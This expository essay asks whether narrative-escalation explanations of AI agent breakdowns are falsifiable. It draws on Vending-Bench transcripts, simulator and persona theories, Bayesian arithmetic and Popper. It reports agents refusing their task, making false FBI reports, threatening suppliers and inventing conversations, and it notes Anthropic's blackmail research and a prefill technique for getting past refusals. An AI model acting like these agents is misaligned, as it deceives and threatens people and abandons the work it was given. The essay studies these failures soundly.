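# Whether narrative-escalation explanations of agent breakdowns are falsifiable

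## What agent breakdowns look like and what a falsifiable explanation is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, in some experiments, manage small businesses. Agents that work for a long time sometimes break down. A breakdown is a lasting loss of useful, task-directed behaviour, whether or not the agent uses emotional language. Some have sent panicked emails or threatened suppliers, while others have stopped doing anything.

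One explanation of agent breakdowns, the story account, is that the model has begun to continue its transcript (the full record of its messages, its tool calls and the replies it received) as if it were a drama. Mechanistic accounts instead attribute breakdowns to identifiable causes, such as a false belief, earlier errors still in the model's input, instructions whose influence has faded, or a habit from training. Critics of the story account object that anyone who knows how a transcript ends can find a story in it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the story account is falsifiable, which roughly means whether it rules out anything an observer might see.

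The word "meltdown" also appears in this literature, with more than one meaning. The researchers who published the best-known transcripts use it for loops of agitated, off-task behaviour. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) uses it for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error, such as a missing file. An agent can melt down in this second sense while still working hard at its task, which is nearly the opposite of a breakdown.

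### How an agent's past becomes its input

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document continues, using a vast collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The resulting base model continues a ghost story as a ghost story and a tax form as a tax form. In post-training, developers make the base model useful for work by training it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the Assistant as a persona, a character with traits and habits that the model can simulate. In their view, post-training refines one of the many characters the base model can already produce.

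A model on its own only turns input text into output text. The surrounding program makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the request and its result to the end of the unchanged prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

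At step forty-one, the model reads what it wrote in the first forty steps along with everything the tools returned. If it wrote an angry email at step ten, that email is part of the text it now has to continue. This effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones is called self-conditioning. Story accounts and mechanistic accounts both rely on it, but they disagree about what in the earlier messages causes the breakdown.

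The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of the conversation so far. Other programs drop the oldest part.

### Vending-Bench

The best-known transcripts of breakdowns come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), a study from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* put nine language models, one at a time, in charge of a simulated vending machine business to test whether a model that can do each part of an easy job can keep doing all of it coherently for months of simulated time.

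The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could search the web, read and write email, and check its bank balance and storeroom. It delegated physical tasks to a sub-agent, a second program that could stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. To buy goods, the agent found wholesalers online and emailed them, and another language model wrote their replies. Orders took a few days to arrive, and the agent got an email when they did. A simple economic model calculated how much customers bought from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

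A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended sooner if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. At each step the model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up later. Most runs consumed about 25 million tokens, presumably because the model reread much of the same history at every step. If the model replied without using a tool, the program automatically sent a message telling it to continue its mission by using its tools. An agent that had given up therefore kept receiving the same message, and each refusal became part of the text it read next.

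Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours. The person finished with $844. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but only three of its five runs made money, and the worst sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory filled up.

### Five runs

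Five of the runs are now standard examples. Backlund and Petersson chose the excerpts to illustrate ways of failing, so the excerpts are not a random sample of what agents do. All five involve confusion over a delivery, which they consider the usual starting point of a breakdown. Words like "despair" describe the text a model produced, whether or not the model had a corresponding internal state.

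In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, the agent got errors after telling the sub-agent to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It also misread the rules, treating ten days without a sale as the point of failure. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it sent a formal notice that the business was closing. The business was still open in the simulation, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent protested against "unauthorized" charges. By its count, $24 had been stolen, equal to twelve daily fees, and $476 remained. At message 359 it wrote to the FBI to report an ongoing financial crime. When the automatic reminder came, it refused to continue because "the business is dead". Its later messages include an imitation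 of an entry in a federal crime database (message 411), a notice declaring, on the authority of the laws of physics, that the business cannot exist (message 430), and a stage direction describing complete silence (message 471). The last message, number 1,076, is empty.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked its storeroom once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed him every day. At first it gave him 30 days before legal action, but it shortened the deadline until he had one second to choose between "complete financial restoration" and "total legal destruction". In that email Haiku demanded $30,926.50, the correct total of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. It later told its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" filing in the small claims court,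 and then a "quantum" one, by which time the claim had risen to $54,520.50. Unlike Sonnet, Haiku kept using its tools throughout these excerpts. How fast it escalated is harder to judge, because Backlund and Petersson print the one-second email twice, numbered 1,460 in one place and 1,081 in the other.

The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, contains hardly any drama. The agent mistook goods in transit for delivered goods and spent a while trying to reach someone who could fix the problem. Then it stopped calling its tools in the required format and typed descriptions of the calls instead. In the published excerpt, it announces that it will advance to the next day, receives the automatic reminder, and repeats the announcement in nearly the same words. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The agent's tone stayed polite and businesslike, but its business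 failed as completely as Sonnet's.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also failed to see that its orders had not arrived, and gave up. At message 1,729 it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, on the verge of collapse and "hoping for a miracle", although it still had about half of its starting money.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, another Google model, is the exception because it recovered. At message 245 it declared that the business had failed. The excerpt then skips to message 970, where the model begs for something to do and offers to "write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine". Two messages later it asks whether it is only a collection of algorithms in a digital prison. By message 1,002 it was narrating itself in the third person, in brackets, as an agent who stares listlessly into the void and checks its inbox with a sigh. At message 1,081 the narrated agent notices the date on an old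 email. The model then found that its products had been delivered, got the sub-agent to stock the machine, and made some sales.

Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company was running the benchmark on Claude Fable 5 by June 2026.

Similar episodes have occurred outside simulations. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to the company's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary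 meeting in which security had explained the episode as a prank, and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in company offices. Many of the models that ran them wrote in an inflated style that seemed to grow over time, as they exchanged messages with themselves and with each other. Their messages to other agents were consistently wordier and less professional than those to customers. In one case, customers wanted refunds, which human staff processed manually, but the staff did not respond for a while. The agent acting as chief executive, a Claude Sonnet 4 model, filled its reasoning with capitalized text about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and produced many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, the company found, the agents' sense of urgency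 grew so strong that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

### The story account and the simulator account

According to the story account, an agent breaks down because the model has begun to continue its transcript as a dramatic story, in which a setback is usually followed by a worse one. Each dramatic message makes further drama more likely, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues next.

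The simulator account is much wider than the story account. It holds that a language model produces text by simulating the characters and processes that could have written it, so it covers ordinary output, such as a correct invoice, as well as a threat of legal annihilation. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a recent version centred on the Assistant, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers, some from 2022. A person can accept the simulator account and reject the story account, because a model that simulates characters could simulate a shopkeeper who gets a delivery date wrong and is too muddled to recover, without following a plot that leads to ruin.

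Marks and colleagues treat the narrower idea as a separate possibility. They suggest that a model might simulate a whole story as well as the Assistant, who is a character in it, and that the story might take an unwelcome turn. They compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad*, with an Assistant that is helpful at first and later becomes corrupted. The Assistant would not intend its own corruption. Someone who knew everything about its personality could still fail to predict the change, because the plot would cause it.

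### Falsifiable claims, auxiliary assumptions and retrodictions

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation and the people making it name that observation before anyone looks. Suppose butter keeps vanishing from a kitchen overnight and someone blames the cat. They can make this falsifiable by predicting that no butter will vanish on nights when the cat is locked out of the kitchen. If butter vanishes on such a night, that counts against blaming the cat. The vaguer claim that something in the house likes butter is compatible with either result.

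The standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his demand that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". His favourite contrast was between Einstein's theory of gravity and psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, and that prediction could have been wrong. For psychoanalysis, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save a child. A psychoanalyst can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of the same sort of impulse into something admirable. Because the theory fits both men, nobody could have used it to predict which of them to expect. Popper did not conclude that such theories are false.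 He thought that they could be useful and that some become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred universe did once astronomers had worked out how to check it.

Almost no claim yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions, which are extra assumptions that can be blamed if the prediction fails. The test of the cat assumes that the kitchen door stays shut all night. If the butter disappears anyway, the cat's accuser may say that the door must have blown open. Popper accepted such moves when they led to new tests, and tape across the door would settle the question the following night. The Internet Encyclopedia gives his example from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be, and the search found Neptune in 1846. Saying only that this cat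 is unusually cunning protects the theory without giving anyone anything further to check.

A retrodiction is an explanation of a result that was already known when the explanation was given. On Wednesday morning the accuser explains that the cat took Tuesday's butter because it had missed its dinner. This may well be true, but the accuser knew about the butter before thinking of the dinner. Philosophers often call this accommodation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates how it differs from prediction with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same sequence of 100 results before the first toss, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the last toss, since 99 correct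 predictions suggest a reliable method.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more if it was made before the evidence was known. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes held that a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson showed that data can strongly support a hypothesis even if it was built to fit them. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 60% of the draws are black, they can reasonably conclude that about 60% of the tickets are black, even though they took that figure from the draws. This inference works because everyone already agrees on how drawing tickets works, and only the proportion is unknown. Agent breakdowns have no such agreed model. The five Vending-Bench transcripts have been public since February 2025, so anyone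 who explains them now, whether by a plot or by a misread delivery date, is offering a retrodiction.

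## The case for explaining breakdowns as escalating stories

The story account combines a general theory of language models with a narrower claim about plots. Several writers developed the general theory between 2022 and 2026 to explain how a model can play a character. The claim about plots, which has received much less attention, is needed to explain why a character running a vending machine would end up writing to the FBI.

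### From simulators to role-play

The general theory takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. As Scott Alexander recounts on his blog Astral Codex Ten, people who thought about the dangers of AI in the 2010s expected it to take one of a few forms, such as an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that language models fit none of them. In Janus's terms, a model trained to predict text is a simulator because it has learned rules for how text develops, and those rules produce the characters in the text. Janus compared the rules to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but have no goals for either.

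If the model is separate from the character it writes, the most likely next line may be bad for the character. A shopkeeper in a story can want to succeed while the plot leads to bankruptcy. Janus mentioned the ambitious villain ruined by his arrogance, a pattern common enough in fiction for a good predictor to learn.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described how an agent's role can change mid-conversation. Developers open the conversation with hidden text that sketches the agent's character and includes sample dialogue. The sketch has to be brief, so later text can extend or overwrite it. The new role depends partly on the tone of the conversation and partly on the training text, which includes novels and screenplays that supply stock characters and "a rich trove of narrative structure". Shanahan and colleagues had in mind the chatbot that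 Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. A conversation that resembles a love triangle can lead the agent to play the rejected lover, and science fiction contains the role of a machine that attacks people to protect itself.

Shanahan and colleagues compared the model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part in advance. Suppose a model playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names one that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never picked one. A vending agent's first message would likewise be compatible with many stories, and the model need not have settled at the start on one that ends in ruin. Shanahan and colleagues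 also pointed out that play-acting has real effects once an agent can send email. For example, a supplier would still receive a threat that the agent wrote in character.

Their paper concentrates on base models, whereas the agents in Vending-Bench had all been through post-training, which might have fixed their character firmly enough to prevent this sort of drift. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a reason to doubt this in *the void* (2025), arguing that developers had specified very little about the Assistant's character. Nostalgebraist thinks most of its noticeable traits either come from people's early choices, perhaps made without much thought, or arose when models filled in details that nobody had supplied. A well-specified character would refuse the same requests every time, but the behavior of a vaguely specified one depends heavily on how the model interprets it in a particular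 run. This could help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran a thriving business in one simulation and closed it within 18 days in another, although chance differences in the first few orders might also help explain it.

However, a vaguely defined character cannot be enough to cause breakdowns. In an April 2026 post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist wrote that assistants' personas seem to have become less coherent as models became more capable. Yet the makers of Vending-Bench said in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that newer models survive the full simulated year every time.

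### A plot that nobody in the story intends

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the simulator account to post-trained models. On this view, the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues support this mainly with evidence about how training on one behaviour changes others.

They are unsure how much of the model's behavior the Assistant's traits explain. At one extreme, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates have goals. They also raise the possibility that the story around the Assistant goes wrong. Besides *Breaking Bad*, they mention *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose sleeper agent does not know that he is one. They suggest such a plot might have a kind of "narrative agency".

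The plot might reflect the intentions of an implied author, whom the model simulates along with the characters. Researchers could then still reason about a humanlike mind. But there might be no author, only a pattern that stories of this kind tend to follow. Marks and colleagues think researchers could study such patterns with many of the methods they use on personas, because patterns and personas both come from the training text.

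The story account is most distinctive when applied to a vending machine business. The simulated shopkeeper can be honest, competent and keen to make money, yet the business fails because the transcript has become the kind of text in which businesses fail.

Marks and colleagues apply the narrative view to an experiment, but one in which the story goes well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose its next task. Heads means an easy question about dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model gave the two results roughly equal chances. One possible explanation is that post-training made the model more likely to continue texts with events that favour the Assistant.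 Marks and colleagues offer other explanations too, and do not think the result settles much. If the narrative explanation is right, a story of collapse has to overcome this tendency towards favourable events.

### How a work log could turn into a drama

The mechanism relies on models using their input as evidence about what kind of document they are continuing, which they still do after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model produced the closing lines of a computer notebook file, as though the sentence were text stored in one. Even the normal formatting does not always prevent this. When a user's entire message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as a computer program. In both cases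 the model abandoned the dialogue for another kind of text, as a genre takeover would require. But these switches were immediate responses to very odd input, whereas a vending agent would have to drift from work log to drama over many messages that each look fairly ordinary.

The model then writes whatever is likely in that kind of document. In a work log, a failed delivery leads to a polite query, while in a thriller it leads to an accusation. Through self-conditioning, the accusation becomes further evidence that the document is a thriller. Marks and colleagues describe a small example. If the reply to a harmful request begins with "Sure", the model infers that the Assistant is complying and goes on to comply. People exploit this to get around a model's refusals by writing the first few words of the reply themselves.

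Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose that a transcript can be only an ordinary work log or a "collapse drama", a story in which a business falls apart. Then:

P(drama | lines) = P(drama) × P(lines | drama) ÷ [P(drama) × P(lines | drama) + P(log) × P(lines | log)]

Suppose a text has a 1% chance of being a drama and a 99% chance of being a work log before any of its lines appear. Suppose also that each escalating line, such as a final warning to a supplier, is three times as likely in a drama as in a work log. The probability of a drama rises to 2.9% after one such line, 8.3% after two and 21% after three. Four lines are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as likely in a drama, so the probability is (0.01 × 81) ÷ (0.01 × 81 + 0.99), or 45%. A fifth line raises it to 71%.

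A model doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly. Marks and colleagues discuss a view of post-training in which a model implicitly weighs hypotheses about who wrote a text and in what circumstances, and training changes the probability of each hypothesis much as Bayes' rule would. They think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version of this view. The example therefore idealizes how a predictor might behave, and nobody has measured the numbers in it.

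Multiplying by three each time also assumes that the lines are independent once the kind of document is known, but real messages are not. Someone who has sent one furious email is likely to send another, whether or not they are a character in a drama, so the second email is weaker evidence of a drama than the first. If the five lines are near copies, the last four may add almost nothing, and the probability stays close to 2.9%. The correct calculation uses the probability of each line given all the earlier ones, under each kind of document. In a long run of similar complaints, that could lower the later ratios from three to nearly one.

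The result also depends on comparing only two kinds of document. Escalating emails also fit an ordinary commercial dispute, in which an angry shopkeeper goes on restocking the machine. Suppose that disputes have a prior probability of 10% and dramas 1%, and that both make an escalating line three times as likely as a work log does. After five independent lines, the probability of a dispute is 88% and that of a drama is only 8.8%. The story account therefore predicts a breakdown only if some lines fit a collapse better than a dispute, such as a notice that the business is closing rather than a demand for a refund.

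The idea that drama feeds itself has a further problem, which is that an ideal predictor's own lines don't make a drama more likely on average. In the simple example with two kinds of document, suppose that a line escalates 30% of the time in a drama and 10% of the time in a work log, and that the probability of a drama starts at 1%. The model then writes an escalating line 10.2% of the time, which raises that probability to 2.9%. The other 89.8% of the time it writes a calm line, which lowers the probability to just under 0.8%. The average stays at exactly 1%. The same is true of every later line, so an ideal predictor that wrote the whole transcript alone would end up in a drama in about one run in a hundred. Self-conditioning would make it settle firmly on one kind of text, usually the work log.

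Breakdowns in Vending-Bench were far more common than that. For the story account to hold, either the starting probability must be much higher or something must push the transcript towards drama. A model might give its own dramatic lines more weight than an ideal predictor would. The push could also come from text the model did not write, and Vending-Bench contained plenty of it, including error messages, daily charges and automatic reminders. A run of such setbacks would fit a story about a failing business, but it would also confuse an agent with a false belief about its deliveries, so setbacks alone cannot show which explanation is right.

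### Details that a plot would explain

The strongest reason to consider a story explanation is that a misread delivery date seems too small a cause for what some agents wrote. A false belief explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku complained to a supplier, but it does not obviously explain a message announcing an "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION", which The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted in its report on the benchmark. The message resembles dialogue from a farce, and on the story account, each threat has to exceed the last because that is how such scenes work. However, a simpler habit of strengthening the wording whenever the model gets no satisfactory answer could eventually produce similar messages.

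Several agents appealed to authorities that did not exist in the simulation. Backlund and Petersson report that in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent looked for a way to reach a chief executive, then wrote to an "Executive Team" about the imminent collapse of the business. It also looked for a vending machine support team, which did not exist either. A story about an ignored warning needs people in power to ignore it, and a model that fills in missing details could invent them. But real employees also take problems to executives and support teams. The invented executives are weak evidence that the agent was following a story, since a model that had learned only from office email might well produce them.

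Both runs build towards a climax. Haiku's deadline shrank from 30 days to one second. Sonnet's closure notice warned that less than 24 hours remained before "critical failure conditions", a countdown based on its misreading of the rules. Sonnet's countdown can be explained without appealing to a story, because an agent that believed it would fail after ten days without a sale had good reason to count the days. Haiku's one-second deadline is harder to explain this way, because no supplier could meet it and so it couldn't help get the money back.

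The stage directions are the best evidence that a transcript can change genre. Gemini 2.0 Flash began to describe its own listlessness in the third person, in brackets, and Sonnet wrote a stage direction describing complete silence. Neither a false belief about a delivery nor a habit of complaining would explain the appearance of a narrator. Gemini had also offered to write a screenplay before the narration began, so its input already contained a suggestion of fiction. Yet Gemini is the agent that recovered, after its narrated character noticed the date on an old email. Even if the model had begun to write fiction, it still returned to work, and the fiction may have been how it did so.

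### How explicitly anyone has applied the account to agents

Marks and colleagues come closest to applying these ideas to agent breakdowns, but they explain the breakdowns by the model's persona and don't suggest that events were following a plot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Other Gemini models expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks. Marks and colleagues think the model probably represents the Assistant as humanlike and predicts that a human in its position would be upset. They explain the vending agent that claimed to be wearing a blazer similarly, as a model drawing on human characters from its training text. A panicky character is enough to explain panic and the resulting bad decisions, and good news might calm such a character down. Marks and colleagues raise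 the narrative view separately, as a general concern about AI assistants, without mentioning a breakdown.

Shanahan and colleagues connected a chatbot's threats to familiar plots, but that chatbot's users could steer the conversation. A vending agent has no user encouraging it, and the breakdowns to be explained are losses of useful behaviour over hundreds of messages.

Backlund and Petersson explain Sonnet's shortest run by its mistakes about the delivery and the rules, after which it became "stressed" (their quotation marks). Petersson told Latent Space that when the FBI did not answer, the agent's messages became more "existential" and it began writing in capitals. Nobody had programmed the FBI to reply. One of the hosts attributed the chaos to repetition, since the agent kept trying to quit and kept seeing another charge. The Decoder called the same episode a "strange escalation spiral",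 a phrase that describes the pattern but not its cause.

The claim that the plot of a story causes an agent to lose useful behaviour goes further than any of these writers do. It extrapolates from what Marks and colleagues wrote about narratives and what Shanahan and colleagues wrote about chatbots.

### Wording, persistence and onset

In the most modest version of this extrapolation, the story shapes only the wording. Something else makes the agent fail, and the training text supplies the language it uses as it fails, so one model writes legal threats and another writes gloomy narration. Most people who accept the simulator account could agree to this. But it would not explain the breakdown itself, because the agent would have failed even without the dramatic language, as o3-mini did while remaining polite throughout.

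In a stronger version of this explanation, an ordinary mistake starts the breakdown, and the agent's dramatic messages then keep it from recovering. By the time Sonnet's goods could have been stocked, its transcript contained a formal closure, a theft and a report to the FBI, and going back to selling snacks would have been an unlikely continuation. This version fits the Bayesian example best, since outside setbacks start the shift toward drama and the accumulated lines then make it hard to reverse. It also makes the story a cause of the failure to recover, so the same agent with the same false belief should recover more often if its earlier messages are calm.

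In the most ambitious version of this explanation, the story starts the breakdown, and the model is already writing a drama when it makes its first serious mistake. The published order of events in Sonnet's shortest run gives this little support. The model made its errors over the missing goods before it searched for emergency contacts, and Backlund and Petersson trace the search to those errors. Defenders of this version would have to argue that the model misread the delivery date because a disaster fit the story it was writing, or that the task resembled the opening of a story all along.

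The second idea has a parallel in Anthropic's 2025 research on whether agents would resort to blackmail. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic used the term "Chekhov's gun" to discuss its artificial prompts, which placed many important pieces of information close together. The term comes from the playwright's advice that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. Vending-Bench's rule that ten days of unpaid fees would end the business is a similar setup. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. We would not expect this if the model misbehaved because it had recognized a contrived plot and was playing along, although a model playing a thriller character might also state that the situation was real, because such characters believe it is.

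## The objection that a story can be fitted to any transcript

A defender of the idea that Claude Opus 4 was playing a part in a thriller in Anthropic's blackmail research could have kept that view whether the model blackmailed more or less when it suspected a test. If it had blackmailed more, the defender could have said that it was knowingly following the script. Critics of the story account suspect that its defenders can always find a reply like this.

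This objection covers three faults. People who explain a transcript as a story may choose the genre after seeing the ending. When a prediction fails, they may blame something other than the explanation, such as the model's limited ability. They may also say only that the model simulated a person who would write such text, which might add nothing to the fact that the model wrote it. Some versions of the story explanation have all three faults, but others can avoid most of them.

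### Choosing the genre after the ending

It is easy to fit a story to a Vending-Bench run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, for example, can be told as a tragedy about a shopkeeper who misreads a date and a rule, closes a solvent business because of it, and treats the ordinary consequences as crimes. He appeals to higher and higher powers, from the executives to the FBI to the laws of physics, and then falls silent.

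The worst o3-mini run contains no rising action, but it closely resembles Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, in which two tramps agree to leave at the end of each act and then do not move. In the run, o3-mini repeatedly wrote that it would advance to the next day but never did.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's output became despairing, but the model then picked up on the date of an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales. These events fit a redemption story, in which the hero gives up hope shortly before a letter turns things around.

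These runs ended in silence, repetition and recovery, and a story fits each of them, as it would if we swapped the endings. If Sonnet had gone back to selling snacks at message 500, its report to the FBI would have been the low point before a redemption. Gemini's run would have been a tragedy if it had stopped for good after asking whether it was trapped in a digital prison.

Duller failures are no harder to turn into a story. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, as Backlund and Petersson describe it, the agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location, when it had not understood how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a business tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other locations. Someone determined to find a plot could call this a quest. Backlund and Petersson also removed the $2 daily fee from some runs of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI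 model. Someone who thought the fee was the threat in the story might have expected the agent to do better without it. Sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. The same person could then explain the result by saying that a story without a threat has no reason to move forward.

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) described an encounter with this kind of reasoning. In 1919 he told the psychiatrist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases in the same way and counted each as support. Like psychoanalysis,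 Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who tries to save one; Adler's explanation for both was feelings of inferiority. Popper came to see this constant fit, which impressed Adler's admirers, as the theory's weakness.

Gould and Lewontin (1979) raised a similar objection in evolutionary biology. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, they argued that many biologists divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each one. When a trait was less than ideal, these biologists explained it as a compromise between adaptations, so imperfections also counted as support for the theory. A reader can easily treat a transcript the same way, dividing it into a countdown, a call to the authorities and a final silence, and giving each a role in the plot.

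The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Any dome that rests on round arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics in these fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for them. The drama in a transcript could likewise be a by-product. An agent that can't solve its problem and has to keep writing will probably produce a lot of complaints, and a long series of them looks like a plot.

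Psychologists call one version of this fault HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defined it as presenting a hypothesis suggested by one's results as though it had come before them. *The Costs of HARKing* compares this to a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. Kerr objected to the pretence, so someone who openly offers a story about Sonnet's run as a guess made afterwards is not HARKing.

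Defenders of the story account can also point out that Janus published *Simulators* more than two years before Vending-Bench, so nobody designed the general theory to fit these transcripts. But the theory allows for every genre in the training text, so it could fit any transcript an agent produced.

### Memorable transcripts and missing counts

The choice of transcripts makes the problem worse. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized research on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend) and compared it to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new meanings, but the researchers recorded the feats that impressed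 them most and did not estimate how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape language, and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and found that they had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long and only requested an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had just learned that frantic signing brought food sooner. Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its supplier may likewise have come only from a habit of strengthening its demands.

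Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who print a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. Backlund and Petersson printed excerpts from six of their 45 runs but did not report how many runs turned dramatic. Sonnet's letter to the FBI is much more quotable than o3-mini's polite repetition, so the most familiar transcripts may make breakdowns seem more theatrical than they usually are.

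One might reply that a single bad transcript justifies concern. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but they don't think anecdotes can establish its cause. In their example, a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in may be cheating or mistaken, and we would need to see whether it keeps happening to know which. Sonnet's transcript proves that an agent can report a $2 fee to the FBI, but we can't tell from it whether another run with the same false belief would end the same way.

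One good reply to the complaint about genre is that defenders of the story account only ever meant it to cover dramatic stories that escalate. On this view, o3-mini's run is not an example, and anyone who reads that run as a Beckett story has abandoned the account. This makes the account more precise, but it then cannot explain o3-mini's breakdown, which ruined the business as completely as the dramatic ones did.

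The other reply is that the model already assigns probabilities to different kinds of text, so the commentator does not get to choose the genre. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a forum post, gives an example that begins like a news report from New York and says that the politician John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. After a few quick samples, its author estimated that code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, assigned about a 90% probability to the text being from the satirical newspaper The Onion. An observer could therefore measure the probabilities a model assigns to genres before knowing how the text ends. For the Vending-Bench runs, however, the only genre labels come from people who have read to the end.

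### What flexibility costs

A small calculation shows why a story that fits everything gets little support from anything. Suppose that an agent has made a serious mistake and that one of four things will follow. It may escalate, repeat itself, quietly stop work or recover. A flexible version of the story account has a genre for each of these, and suppose that it treats the four genres as equally likely. Even if each genre always leads to its own ending, the probability of any particular ending is only:

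P(ending) = P(genre) × P(ending | genre) = 25% × 100% = 25%

Someone who explains the run afterwards will name the right genre and point out that a story of that kind was bound to end that way. That is true, but it leaves out the 25% chance of being in that kind of story. Without this factor, the theory would give each of the four endings a probability of 100%, for a total of 400%.

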